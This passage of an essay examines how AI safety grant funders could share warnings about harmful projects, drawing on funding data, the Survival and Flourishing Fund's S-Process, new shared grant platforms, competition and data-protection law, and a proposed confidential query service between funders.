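| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $30 million | 8 |
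| Lightcone Commons | None | None | $20 million | 2 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $20 million | 2 |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $6 million | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact | None | None | $4 million | 1 |

Together these funders have just over 100 staff and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. The total counts some money twice, because funders sometimes give through each other. The bulletin also leaves out government programmes.

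Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the money of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its AI safety commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that it committed another $352 million in August 2026. To move faster, it now requires active approval from only one person besides the grant's main investigator. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. It also expects to keep refusing good proposals to focus on its top priorities, so its refusal, without a stated reason, is very weak evidence that a project is harmful.

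Longview mainly advises wealthy donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on which grants to make. Manifund publishes applications and lets its regrantors decide alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, runs a smaller fund that has made two rounds of grants. The fund will spend its remaining money on narrow research projects, according to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

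The Long-Term Future Fund used to be one of the main sources of small grants. It has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). In August 2026 its managers announced that they were closing it. They plan to give about $0.9 million of the remaining money to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and to distribute about $2.8 million themselves. Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

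### New donors and old connections

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Some funders had been preparing for its employees to become donors. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, an announcement from earlier that year, predicted that billions of dollars would flow into AI safety from employees of AI companies, other new donors and growing foundations. Coefficient Giving considered it unclear how much money would arrive and when.

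It is too early to tell whether the share sale has added independent donors. Employees often have to wait months after a company goes public before they can sell their shares, and there are no public figures yet on donations from the sale. If many new donors appear and each judges projects alone, the unilateralist's curse will get worse. Suppose, as before, that each funder wrongly approves 5% of harmful projects. With fifty funders instead of ten, the chance that at least one approves a particular harmful project rises from 40% to 92% if their judgements are independent, or from 20% to 32% if the correlation between their judgements is 0.3.

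The existing funders are not very independent of one another. Oliver Habryka helped develop the Survival and Flourishing Fund's selection process, helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund and started Lightcone Commons, whose first donors include Tallinn and Moskovitz. One critic looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at five large funders and found almost nobody with grantmaking experience outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The critic was not neutral, because he had led an advocacy group that depended on such funders, but the overlap is easy to see. The overlap makes it easier for funders to talk privately, but also more likely that they will share blind spots. Donors from AI companies may have different blind spots, but they will know less about which projects other funders have refused.

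### What counts as a dangerous project

AI safety funders mainly worry about four kinds of harm: work that advances AI capabilities, careless handling of dangerous findings, untrustworthy leaders, and advocacy that backfires. They disagree about some of these much more than others.

Work that mainly makes AI systems more capable may bring dangerous systems closer. Grant evaluators in one round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund agreed that speeding up the most advanced AI was bad. But it can be hard to tell whether a project does this, because research on understanding or controlling a model may also help someone improve it. Some funders also don't treat faster progress as a harm. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Schmidt Sciences funds both safety research and work to accelerate AI capabilities. A project that one funder rejects because it advances AI could therefore appeal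 to another for the same reason.

Some safety research produces findings that could help people cause harm, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards. Most funders would want researchers to handle such findings carefully, but they may disagree about how much to publish. By default, the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires grantees to release their software and other intellectual property openly. It makes exceptions where openness would defeat the purpose of the work, such as for the design of parts meant to reveal tampering.

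Few funders would knowingly support someone who fakes data or breaks contracts. They usually disagree about whether an accusation is true, since much of the evidence is rumours and private complaints.

Advocacy is the most disputed category. A combative campaigner might turn politicians against AI safety, but funders may disagree about whether a particular campaigner is combative or just honest. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI development and systems for switching AI off. Someone who thinks such demands discredit the field might consider even a well-run campaign for them harmful. The question is also hard to settle afterwards, because nobody can observe what the politicians would have done without the campaign.

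### Projects the Long-Term Future Fund refused

A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund once published nine examples to show other donors what they might not know about an application. Many of the projects later got money from other funders or private donors.

Several applications had looked promising until the grantmaker consulted someone who knew the field better. One academic claimed to have a new line of research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field said it was already common. In another case, neither the grantmaker nor colleagues could see how the proposed safety work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. Two other applicants had received grants from the fund before. One had produced no results and given no explanation, and the other's results were mediocre.

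Two refusals depended on information that was not in the applications. In one, the grantmaker saw a record that another funder had already turned the applicant down, asked why, and learned of serious doubts about the project leader's competence, which mattered because the field was sensitive. In the other, a colleague had heard rumours about the applicant. The grantmaker investigated and found enough evidence of problems with integrity or character to refuse. The account gives plagiarism, faked data and harm to colleagues as examples of what such an investigation might find.

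Some donors had also paid for projects because they were confident that the Long-Term Future Fund would approve them and thought they could pay faster than the fund could. One of the fund's managers looked into these grants and found that the fund had already refused several of the projects. The manager doubted that some of the others would have met its standard. An information cascade normally starts with a real decision, but these donors followed one they only assumed the fund would make. They could have corrected the mistake by sending the fund a single message.

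In another case, the grantmaker had minor worries about an applicant and wanted to investigate further, but a different funder approved the project first, apparently without making the same checks. The grantmaker later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. If those worries had been enough to block the grant, a sound project would have lost this funding.

These cases show how a second funder can miss something important, but not how often it happens. The grantmaker changed details and combined some cases to protect the applicants, and chose examples partly for their relevance to harm. Even so, only four of the nine raise the possibility of harm, and most of the others concern the quality of the work. The fund most often refused projects because it expected too little benefit for the money. The account doesn't report that any project funded elsewhere did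 damage, and the only later outcome it describes is from the case in which the worries proved unfounded.

Other grantmakers have disagreed about how much adverse selection there is in this field. In an earlier discussion, one person warned that good applications find money quickly while risky ones go from funder to funder. An organiser of a network of individual donors replied that many of the applications the network received would probably achieve very little but were not especially risky. If that is typical, a donor who funds projects that others rejected will more often waste money than cause a disaster.

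The Long-Term Future Fund had several reasons not to publish its refusals. Its assessments could contain information that others had given in confidence, and public criticism might humiliate applicants or deter good ones. Writing up each case would take time, and other funders might copy the fund's decisions without thinking. But other funders often did not ask whether the fund had refused a project, and applicants did not always mention a refusal.

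### Private checks between funders

When funders ask each other about an application, they usually send a private message to someone they know. According to one manager, the Long-Term Future Fund and a team at Open Philanthropy did this semi-systematically for about a year. Data protection and the general sensitivity of the information still made it hard to discuss most applications.

Smaller funders have checked with other funders less often. Early in Manifund's history, someone who worked on its grants estimated that it had done so for two of about 20 grants. It hadn't checked more often mainly because it didn't want to bother the other funders. He thought checks were worthwhile for large grants, such as those above $50,000, but could take up too much of the grantmakers' time for smaller ones.

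A threshold like this would exempt many projects that a single funder can easily pay for. Manifund's 234 grants in 2025 averaged about $26,000, so most would probably not require a check. Grant size is also a poor guide to potential harm, because someone can publish a dangerous method or run a damaging campaign on very little money. A more sensible rule would select projects for checks by the type of work as well as the cost.

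Answering other funders' questions takes little time compared with the money involved. If Manifund had asked three other funders about every grant it made in 2025, and each reply had taken 15 minutes, the replies would have taken about 175 hours. That is roughly a month of one person's work for $6 million in grants.

Delay is a bigger problem, because the slowest reply determines how long the applicant waits. If five funders each have an 80% chance of replying within two days, all five will do so only about a third of the time. A funder can set a deadline and then go ahead without the missing replies, but it must not assume that silence means there are no concerns, since the person who knows of a problem may be on holiday.

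Funders that make grants in rounds can save time by sending their questions in one batch. They might send another funder a list of 40 applicants they are considering and ask it to name any that worry it, which interrupts that funder once instead of 40 times. Batching questions is harder for a funder that accepts applications continuously and promises quick answers, as the Transformative AI Fund hopes to do.

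### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the most structured way of sharing opinions, although the participants are individual evaluators who advise a funder, not separate funders. It calls them recommenders and calls the method the S-Process. The S stands for simulation, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* explains. A round has seven main steps:

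1. An applicant fills in a form that also requests a speculation grant, which is an early payment that a trusted person can approve before the full review. More than 95% of the applications that past rounds evaluated had received one, though a recommender can add an application without it.
2. The funders agree on four to twelve recommenders, who skim every eligible application and investigate some of them.
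3. For each application, each recommender draws a curve showing how much good every additional dollar would do.
4. The recommenders meet to discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
5. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them directs.
6. Software works out the grants. In one earlier round, it gave the recommenders turns at assigning $1,000 to whichever project they valued most, until the money ran out.
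7. The funder makes any final changes and decides which grants to pay.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process gives recommenders a good opportunity to learn from each other before anyone makes a final decision, but it then allows the most enthusiastic one to fund a project that the others would have left out. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that the system is designed to generally favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, rather than those that everyone likes.

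In 2025 the fund recommended $34.33 million in grants. About 10% of this, $3.58 million, came from an imaginary recommender whose curves were the average of the real recommenders' curves. The twelve real recommenders worked in three groups, and some projects got all their recommended money from one group. For example, the group concerned with freedom recommended $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, while the other two groups and the imaginary recommender recommended nothing.

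A recommender from an earlier round that gave out $9.6 million reported that the software made little distinction between a project someone considered mediocre and one they considered terrible, because neither would receive money from that person. The recommender said that opponents could try to persuade a project's supporters, and that several projects lost their funding after others called them harmful. In an extreme case, opponents could have issued an ultimatum, but nobody did.

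At first, any recommender in that round could also keep a grant off the public list without stopping the payment. The recommenders unanimously gave up this power because they feared that anyone who did not use it would seem to endorse the grant. By 2025, recommenders could instead publicly disown a grant, which the fund then marked with an asterisk. Only two grants received asterisks that year: $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, which at least two recommenders disowned, and $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology. The announcement does not give the reasons, so another funder would have to ask for them.

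The earlier recommender suggested letting people enter negative values for harmful projects, which would matter most for the average. Suppose one of six recommenders gives a project a value of 10 and the other five think it is harmful. If the lowest value they can enter is zero, the average is 1.7 and the project may still receive money. If the five each enter −5, the average is −2.5 and the project receives nothing from the average recommender, though the one who gave it a 10 could still fund it.

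The same recommender said that usually only one person independently investigated an organisation, often for a few hours, and that some grants of $100,000 or more had remarkably little research behind them. Recommenders relied on existing impressions and copied earlier funding decisions, which he called information cascades. Discussion cannot correct a mistaken impression that everyone in the meeting relies on.

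### Shared applications and platforms

Two new platforms make it easier for funders to see the same applications. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes the first, which uses a version of the S-Process but is open to many funders. The platform imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and participating funders were expected to give $15 million to $25 million in its first round.

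Funders on Lightcone Commons can read the applications and most of the evaluations before they commit money. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and by default every other evaluator and funder can see the ranking. Evaluators earn a fee on grants they recommend. When two funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets, so each has a financial reason to find out what the other plans.

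The platform could become a useful record of warnings, because evaluators in later rounds will be able to see earlier comments that their writers shared widely. Evaluators can also limit who sees a sensitive comment. But they do not have to read every application, so if an evaluator leaves a project out of a ranking without a written comment, the next funder cannot tell whether the evaluator thought it was dangerous, considered it a poor use of money or never opened the application.

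No funder or evaluator can block another's grant. Habryka wants people with very different views to be able to criticise each other's plans and still share the cost of projects they agree on. Funders can also give chosen individuals a budget to spend without waiting for the quarterly round. This helps projects that need money quickly, but it also lets more people approve a project alone. Each funder decides how closely to review these payments.

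The second platform, grantmaking.ai, is a public database for new donors. Applicants can maintain a profile that shows how much money they need and where they have applied, while reviewers publish their favourite projects and explain their choices. A profile could reveal an earlier refusal only if the applicant chose to include it. The platform's first round offers $1 million in small grants, including $100,000 for the best commenters to give away (*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, 2026).

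When its founders announced the project, they had not decided how to handle negative comments. They recognised that criticism could be informative but might hurt people if it was public. One option they considered was to show such comments only to verified funders. Until they settle this, donors may find it much easier to learn who supports a project than who thinks it is dangerous.

Rules on sharing applications also make it easier to find support for a project than to warn other funders about it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund may pass an application to other funders that might want to support it, but needs the applicant's permission to share its evaluations more widely. The Long-Term Future Fund transferred applications only with permission, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). It could send a promising project to its successor even after declining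 to fund it. These rules protect applicants' privacy and help good projects find money, but an applicant with something to hide can refuse permission.

The fund's closure could also make its past refusals harder to use. Its managers have described how they will transfer applications, but not what will happen to the private reasons for nine years of decisions. Its former head will advise the successor, and some managers will work on Lightcone Commons, so they may still remember much of this reasoning, but a new donor would need to know whom to ask.

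### Should funders accept many failures?

Someone at Manifund replied to the Long-Term Future Fund's examples by questioning whether funders should put much effort into avoiding adverse selection. A university admitting students needs to avoid weak ones, but an investor in new companies can accept 99 failures if the hundredth becomes enormously valuable. He thought AI safety funding was more like investing in new companies, so funders should worry most about missing a rare success.

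His own experience supported this view. Manifold, a prediction market company he had worked on, looked unpromising when it first sought money. The start-up programme Y Combinator turned it down, but a small grant programme funded it. One success is weak evidence, especially from someone who benefited, and in the earlier test on conference papers, a single keen reviewer was no better than chance at spotting papers that others would cite. But the example shows why a funder shouldn't assume that another's refusal was right.

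Another commenter answered that an investor can lose only the money they put in, but an AI safety grant can do damage far beyond its cost. A grant might fund an outreach campaign that alienates the people it is meant to persuade, or support someone who releases dangerous information without consulting others.

The person at Manifund agreed this was possible but said it depended on how the best and worst outcomes compared. He made up two sets of 100 projects, with 95 in each having almost no effect. The table adds the results of funding every project and of using a screening process that, on average, stops half of the harmful projects and a tenth of the very good ones.

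| | One project worth +1,000 and four worth −100 | Two projects worth +1,000 and three worth −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund everything | +600 | −1,000 |
| Screen for harm | +700 | +300 |

Screening can help in both cases, though much more in the second. In the first case, it is worthwhile only if it is at least two and a half times as likely to stop a harmful project as a very good one. A process that stopped half of the harmful projects and a third of the very good ones would reduce the total from 600 to about 467. In the second case, the same process would be much better than funding everything.

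The argument for accepting failures is stronger against screening for merit than against asking other funders whether they know of a specific danger. A project that will succeed may look odd or badly organised at first, but faked data or a history of careless publication is not an early sign of a great success. A funder can ask about such things without requiring everyone to like the project.

The Transformative AI Fund has adopted much of the investor's approach. It describes its funding as early-stage, fast and "tolerant of failure", and expects occasional great successes to make up for many grants that achieve little or nothing. That reasoning doesn't account for projects that could do harm, and a fund that pays quickly also needs a way to identify them.

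## What would have to change for a small field

Export licensing officials check requests against published lists of goods, and development banks share findings of misconduct that the accused company could contest. AI safety funders can't copy these arrangements unchanged, because they have neither a common list of dangerous projects nor a procedure for contesting a refusal.

### Disagreement about harm

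The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 shows how hard it can be to agree on what is harmful. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the head of the company that runs the fund's grant process said the round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company also didn't carry out some of the grants evaluators had recommended. It does not want to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, but two careful people could easily apply that standard differently.

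The fund now consults a panel of nine outside organisations about grants whose balance of good and bad effects is disputed. It asked them to give a positive or negative opinion on 30 to 35 proposed grants, or to abstain. The panel only advises, and the company says its earlier messages wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants.

If funders named the kind of harm in each warning, as EU governments do when they refuse arms exports, they could share warnings without agreeing on everything. A funder that doesn't object to faster AI progress could ignore warnings about that and still take notice of a warning about careless handling of dangerous findings.

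### Recognisable applicants

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) changes details and merges cases to protect applicants the Long-Term Future Fund refused. A register can't do this, because its members need accurate entries.

Leaving out an applicant's name would do little to hide who they are. Suppose there are 2,000 past applicants, and an entry gives a research topic shared by one in 20 of them, a country shared by one in ten and a career stage shared by one in five. If these details are unrelated, only about two people will fit all three. Funders would have to protect applicants by limiting what an entry contains and who can read it.

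### Dependence on a few funders

Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the field's money, so its refusals will influence other funders the most. Its donor Dustin Moskovitz also funded $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. An applicant who turns to a different funder may therefore still be asking for Moskovitz's money.

Some funders treat a project's lack of support from another funder as a refusal, even though that funder may never have turned it down. In the discussion under Linch's post, Dawn Drescher, who co-founded a funding platform, reported hearing funders reason that if the Long-Term Future Fund had not supported a project in its area, something was probably wrong with the project. Another commenter suggested that funders should defer to others more when most of the field does its own research, and less when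 most of the field defers. A newcomer can't tell which is the case, so each warning should state whether the funder reached its view independently.

Linch also worries that people may be afraid to make justified criticisms when a field has only one or a few funders. An applicant who thinks a warning is unfair would have to complain to the organisation that may judge their next application. Funders that receive money from other funders, as BlueDot Impact does from Coefficient Giving, might likewise hesitate to approve a project that their own donor considers dangerous.

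Applicants can't contest a reason for rejection that they never hear. Linch once wrote fairly detailed feedback for an applicant but followed advice not to send it. Linch also wanted roughly three times as much grantmaking capacity before making feedback a priority. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew a recommended grant because it objected to the applicant's public statements. The applicant knew the reason, and other funders could read the statements for themselves. A private warning might not let the applicant learn the reason or let other funders check it.

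### Investors outside any agreement

Linch hoped that charitable funders would talk to each other by default, but saw no way to coordinate systematically with academic groups, government bodies or rich individuals. Commercial investors would be even harder to include. If a charity refused to fund software because it would make AI more capable, an investor might want it for the same reason, so a leaked warning could attract investment. The EU addresses a similar danger by banning the commercial use of information about refused arms exports.

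Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder, also expects to make several investments in AI and biosecurity companies over the coming years. By default it will donate its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. A company that Coefficient Giving refuses can still raise money from ordinary investors.

### Why results would be hard to measure

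Even a very successful register might not produce a visible result for decades. Suppose that funders make two harmful grants a year and a register cuts this to one. They would make about 2*T* harmful grants in the *T* years before the change and about *T* in the *T* years after it, a difference of *T*. If the grants are independent, each total follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. The standard deviation of the difference is therefore √(2*T* + *T*), or √(3*T*).

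Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With a normal approximation, this requires the expected difference to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations. Setting *T* equal to 2.8 × √(3*T*) gives

*T* = 2.8² × 3 ≈ 24.

To detect the improvement reliably, researchers would need about 24 years of data from before the register and another 24 from after it. With five years on each side, they would detect it only about a quarter of the time. In a field ten times the size, where the register cut harmful grants from 20 a year to ten, less than two and a half years on each side would be enough.

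These figures assume that someone notices every harmful grant. If people noticed only half of them, the wait would double to 47 years on each side. Growth would also distort the comparison. If the number of grants doubled just as the register started, and the register cut harmful grants from four a year to two, funders would still make as many as before, so the register would seem to have done nothing. The field is growing at about that rate. The total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended nearly doubled between its 2025 round and its main 2026 round.

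Funders could learn more quickly whether a register helps by testing themselves with invented applications, as GAO tested ethics boards. They would agree to the tests in advance, and an outsider would then plant applications containing a hidden danger that one funder already knew about. If the other funders caught 40% of these without a register and 80% with it, about 20 to 25 applications in each condition would be enough to show the difference. The tests would take reviewers' time, and invented dangers might be easier to spot than real ones.

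Another quick measure is how often a warning changes a funder's decision. If warnings changed six of 30 decisions in a year, the true rate would probably be between 10% and 37%. These changes would show that funders used the information, but not that their new decisions were better.

### Competition law and student aid

Competition law restricts agreements between organisations that would otherwise act independently. The nearest US precedent for funders is the Third Circuit's *U.S. v. Brown University in Providence in State of R.I.* (1993), a federal appeals court ruling on an agreement that MIT and the eight Ivy League universities made in 1958. They promised to give student aid only for financial need. They also shared applicants' financial details and met each April to agree on how much a family should pay if more than one of them had admitted the student.

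In 1991 the government sued the Ivy League universities and MIT under the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* accused them of conspiring to limit price competition for students who received aid. The Ivy League universities agreed to stop, but MIT fought the case, according to MIT News' *Vest Hopes for Fresh Look at Antitrust Aid Case*.

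The Third Circuit held that the law applied because setting aid was part of setting tuition, which made it commercial. But it sent the case back because the lower court had not properly considered MIT's argument that the agreement helped competition and served social goals. An economics paper, *Antitrust and Higher Education*, later found that the agreement had no effect on the average tuition students paid. This is evidence against the claim that the universities used the agreement to raise revenue, although students who would have won merit awards may still have lost money.

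Judge Weis, one of the three judges in *United States v. Brown University*, would have ruled for MIT outright. He considered student aid to be charity, and he thought the Sherman Act was never meant to cover charity. He borrowed an example from a legal treatise, in which two philanthropists agree that one will care for the homeless on the east side of town and the other on the west. In his view, it would still be charity if they also agreed on a formula for sharing out the aid.

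Weis was in the minority, so his opinion is not binding. But most AI safety funders resemble the philanthropists he described more than they resemble a university, because they don't sell anything to the people they support. The majority's reason for applying the law therefore doesn't fit them well, though it might fit a member that sells something. If AI developers helped run a register and it led several funders to refuse money to a developer's competitor, the arrangement could look like a boycott.

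Weis also mentions a temporary law that Congress passed in 1992, while the case was pending. It let universities agree on general principles for student aid but banned them from discussing individual students. The law did not cover other kinds of grant, but its distinction between general principles and individual cases is awkward for a register, whose purpose is to discuss individual cases. A shared definition of harm would be easier to defend than a shared decision about one applicant. It also helps if each member stays free to approve the project.

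Universities are still in court over student aid. In 2022 former students sued 17 universities, whose group had relied on a later exemption from the law. LCW's *Court allows claims challenging universities coordinated financial aid methodology to move forward* explains their claim that several universities did not meet the exemption's conditions and that the group kept coordinating after the exemption expired. Ten of the universities settled for a total of $284 million, according to WHYY's *Judge approves $284M settlement with plaintiffs for 10 of 17 universities*.

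In August 2026 an appeals court agreed to review whether the case against five other universities could proceed as a class action (The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell, Four Other Universities May Appeal Class Certification*, 2026). The trial must wait for the outcome (Law360's *Ill. Aid-Fixing Trial Delayed As 7th Circ. Review Proceeds*). A charitable purpose may help a defendant win such a case, but it doesn't prevent years of expensive litigation.

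The UK and the EU have similar bans on agreements that restrict competition. The bans apply to any body engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form. A foundation that only gives money away has a good argument that it falls outside them, but a funder that also invests in companies has a weaker argument, at least for its investments.

### Data protection and the construction blacklist

Data protection law is a bigger obstacle in Britain and the EU, because a warning about a small project nearly always identifies a person. In the best-known British case, Ian Kerr kept a secret list of construction workers for about 15 years. Hunton's *ICO dawn raid uncovers covert database of construction workers* reports that firms paid him £3,000 a year, plus £2.20 each time they asked about someone. His files covered union activity, politics and personal relationships, with remarks such as "Irish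 ex-Army, bad egg".

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, seized the files in 2009, which contained details of more than 3,200 workers. An ICO official told Building, a trade magazine, that the firms had paid for the information without the workers' knowledge, so the workers could not correct mistakes. The ICO ordered 14 firms to stop using the information and to be open with job applicants about any information they get from others.

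A court fined Kerr £5,000 for failing to register with the ICO, and a fine was the only penalty available, according to Out-Law's *Builders' blacklist compiler fined £5,000 under DPA*. The consequences for the workers lasted much longer. A letter from the ICO to people who might have been on the list shows that it was still trying to trace them four years after the raid (Arnold, 2013). Many of the entries were too old and incomplete to identify anyone.

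A register of dangerous projects would have a much better purpose than Kerr's files on union activists. But private messages between funders have some of the same faults as those files. The applicant may not know about the messages, can't correct them and doesn't know how long funders will keep them.

The law is also stricter now. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in its own version after Brexit, funders need a lawful reason to share personal information. The most likely one is a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the applicant. An organisation that receives information about an applicant from another source must normally tell the applicant within a month. Applicants can usually see what the organisation holds about them, ask it to correct errors and object to its use of the information. The organisation must delete the information once it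 is no longer needed. The largest fines are £17.5 million in the UK and €20 million in the EU, or 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

Information about a person's political opinions, health or criminal offences has extra protection. This affects warnings about advocacy, because a note that a campaigner is too radical may reveal the person's politics.

The United States has no general federal privacy law for private organisations, and many state laws exempt charities. An American funder may still have to follow European rules if it has an office in Europe, and its European partners must follow them before they share anything with it. For a register with American and European members, it would probably be simplest to apply the European rules to everyone.

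### Defamation

A funder that warns others about an applicant could also face a claim for defamation, which means damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. Telling only one other funder is enough to create the risk.

In England, an applicant who sues a funder for defamation must show that the funder's statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. The funder can defend itself by proving that the statement was true or that it was an honest opinion based on facts. English law also protects some statements made without malice to a person with a proper interest in hearing them, such as job references. In the United States, the applicant generally has to prove that the statement was false and that the funder was at fault, and many states protect honest communication between people with a common interest. The law varies between EU countries, and some treat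 defamation as a crime.

The wording of a warning makes a large difference because a funder may have to prove an accusation such as "The applicant fakes data" in court. If it instead writes "We refused because publishing these methods could help criminals," it is stating an opinion about the project and can give its reasons.

### The dispute over private warnings

Funders also disagree about which warnings are fair to pass on. In the discussion under the post, Linch replied to two critics who write as Yellow and Tiresias. The table compares their views, with a dash where someone didn't address the point.

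| Information | Linch | Yellow | Tiresias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal fell below the first funder's threshold | Keep private | Let others judge for themselves | Keep private |
| An earlier grant had poor results that anyone can see | Keep private | Publish if the grant was large; overlook one small failure | Share if the funder evaluated the work itself |
| An earlier grant had poor results that only the first funder saw | Share | Same as above | Same as above |
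| An outside expert thinks the work is weak or not new | Share if the next funder lacks the expertise | Let others judge for themselves | Keep private |
| There is good evidence of plagiarism or faked data | Share the funder's judgement, and the evidence if its source agrees | Publish | Share |
| The applicant explained a failure in confidence | Keep private | – | – |

All three think that a funder shouldn't pass on an ordinary judgement that a proposal wasn't good enough. They disagree most about whether to share expert opinions. Linch gives the invented example of someone who claims to have a new approach to asteroid risks, when an adviser knows that the approach is standard. Linch would pass on the adviser's opinion, because other funders may be too busy to find such an adviser. Yellow would rather they found their own adviser, because one acquaintance's opinion could otherwise decide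 an application at every funder.

Yellow's broader objection is that most reasons for not publishing a warning are also reasons for not sharing it privately. Information that is too sensitive or subjective to publish can still do harm when funders share it among themselves. In most cases, Yellow favors either publishing the warning or dropping it.

This leaves out cases where publishing a complaint would do more damage than sending it privately. Someone who complains about an applicant may fear retaliation, and a false accusation does more harm when everyone can read it. Drescher prefers openness because it lets people correct rumours. If a rumour claimed that an applicant was a drug addict, a long-term flatmate could deny it. But the applicant might prefer that strangers had never heard it.

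Another commenter was uncomfortable with funders telling each other things they wouldn't tell the applicant. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, suggested a channel where only funders could post but anyone could read, and said he would be happy to share his thoughts publicly 97% of the time. The remaining 3% might include many of the most important warnings.

*We're building grantmaking.ai* promised to publish every application, review and decision in the first grant round. The platform's founders would also leave out of the database anyone who asked, so an applicant could avoid criticism there by opting out.

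People in Britain and the EU can usually ask to see what an organisation has written about them, so the law partly settles whether applicants should see warnings. Showing warnings also lets applicants correct a mistake or make the project safer before applying elsewhere. A warning about a project can normally be shown without exposing anyone, but accusations about a person's conduct often rely on a witness who needs protection, so they need a proper investigation and don't belong in the same system.

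### A query service

One proposal from within the field is for funders to tell a trusted third party which projects they have refused. A funder considering an application could then ask whether anyone had refused the same project, and the third party would put it in touch with those who had.

The proposal's main advantage over an open database is that funders don't see each other's refused applications unless they ask about a particular one. A donor with a high tolerance for risk couldn't browse for projects that others had considered too dangerous. The proposal also reveals less than a group chat, another idea from the discussion under Linch's post. In a group chat, a funder would have to name the applicant it was considering to every member.

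As proposed, the service would record every refusal. Recording only harm flags would be better, because storing other refusals would be harder to justify under data protection law. Most queries would then return no flag, which funders must not mistake for evidence that a project is safe.

Finding a suitable operator would be difficult. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's panel includes organisations that work on AI safety, but such organisations may want grants from the same funders. A law firm would be more independent, but it might not recognise a refused project resubmitted under a new title. A former grantmaker with no current ties to any funder or applicant might be the best choice, though there can't be many.

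The workload should be manageable. If the operator spent five minutes on each of 1,500 queries a year and two hours on each of 80 new flags, the total would be 285 hours a year, or less than one day a week.

### One application from start to finish

An invented case shows how such a service could work. In March 2027 two researchers ask Funder A for $80,000 to build software that finds ways around AI models' safeguards. They plan to publish everything it finds. Funder A refuses because it thinks criminals would use the results.

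Funder A writes a flag that names the researchers and describes the project in a sentence. The flag gives the kind of harm, the reason for the concern and a person to contact. It also states that Funder A reached its view independently, and it contains nothing about the researchers' characters.

Funder A sends the full text of the flag to the researchers and gives them two weeks to reply before any other funder can see it. They answer that they will now tell developers about each weakness 90 days before publishing it. Funder A considers this an improvement but keeps the flag because it doubts that 90 days is long enough. The service stores the reply with the flag.

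In September the researchers send the revised plan to Funder B under a new title. Funder B tells applicants on its form that it uses the service. Its reviewer puts the chance of serious harm at 5% and recommends the grant. The reviewer must submit this judgement before the service will run a search, so that the flag cannot influence it. The operator then recognises the researchers and the method, and sends Funder B the flag and the reply.

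Funder B can read these without Funder A finding out, which protects a funder that depends on another for money. In this case Funder B asks to talk, and Funder A has five working days to respond. Funder A explains that developers took six months to fix a similar weakness the year before. The reviewer, who did not know this, raises the estimated chance of serious harm to 20%. Funder B approves the grant on the condition that the researchers don't publish a weakness until the developer has fixed it or an independent expert has agreed that publication is safe.

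Funder B reports its decision and reasons to the service. If it had refused only because of Funder A's concern, the record would have included that reason and expired with the original flag. The flag lapses in March 2029 unless Funder A has new evidence, in which case Funder A must notify the researchers again.

In this example, the project becomes safer twice, first when the researchers are told what was wrong and again when Funder B learns something that only Funder A knew. Funder A could have told the researchers without any service, so a funder that wants to start immediately could begin by giving applicants its reasons whenever it refuses a project because of expected harm.

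### Obstacles that remain

The researchers in the example could reply to the flag but could not have it removed. A real appeal would need a reviewer with the power to remove flags, and the funders whose flags were under review would probably pay that reviewer. They could pay several years in advance and give up the right to dismiss the reviewer, but applicants might still doubt the reviewer's independence.

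Even with the service, funders would disagree about what counts as harm. They could start with dangerous research findings, where they disagree least, and add advocacy once they had some experience. That would make the flags more reliable, but at first it would exclude the kind of project they argue about most.

The hardest problem is that the service helps only funders who use it, and the most lenient have the least reason to. In the earlier example of ten independent funders, eight wrongly approve 5% of harmful projects and two approve 30%, so a harmful project has a 67% chance of getting money. If the service halves the error rate of the eight careful funders but the other two ignore it, the chance falls only to 60%. If the two lenient funders also use it and halve their errors, the chance falls to 41%.

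New donors might join if the service saved them work, for example by giving them access to experienced reviewers. Commercial investors would have less reason to join, and charitable funders could hardly invite them without showing them which projects might make AI more capable.
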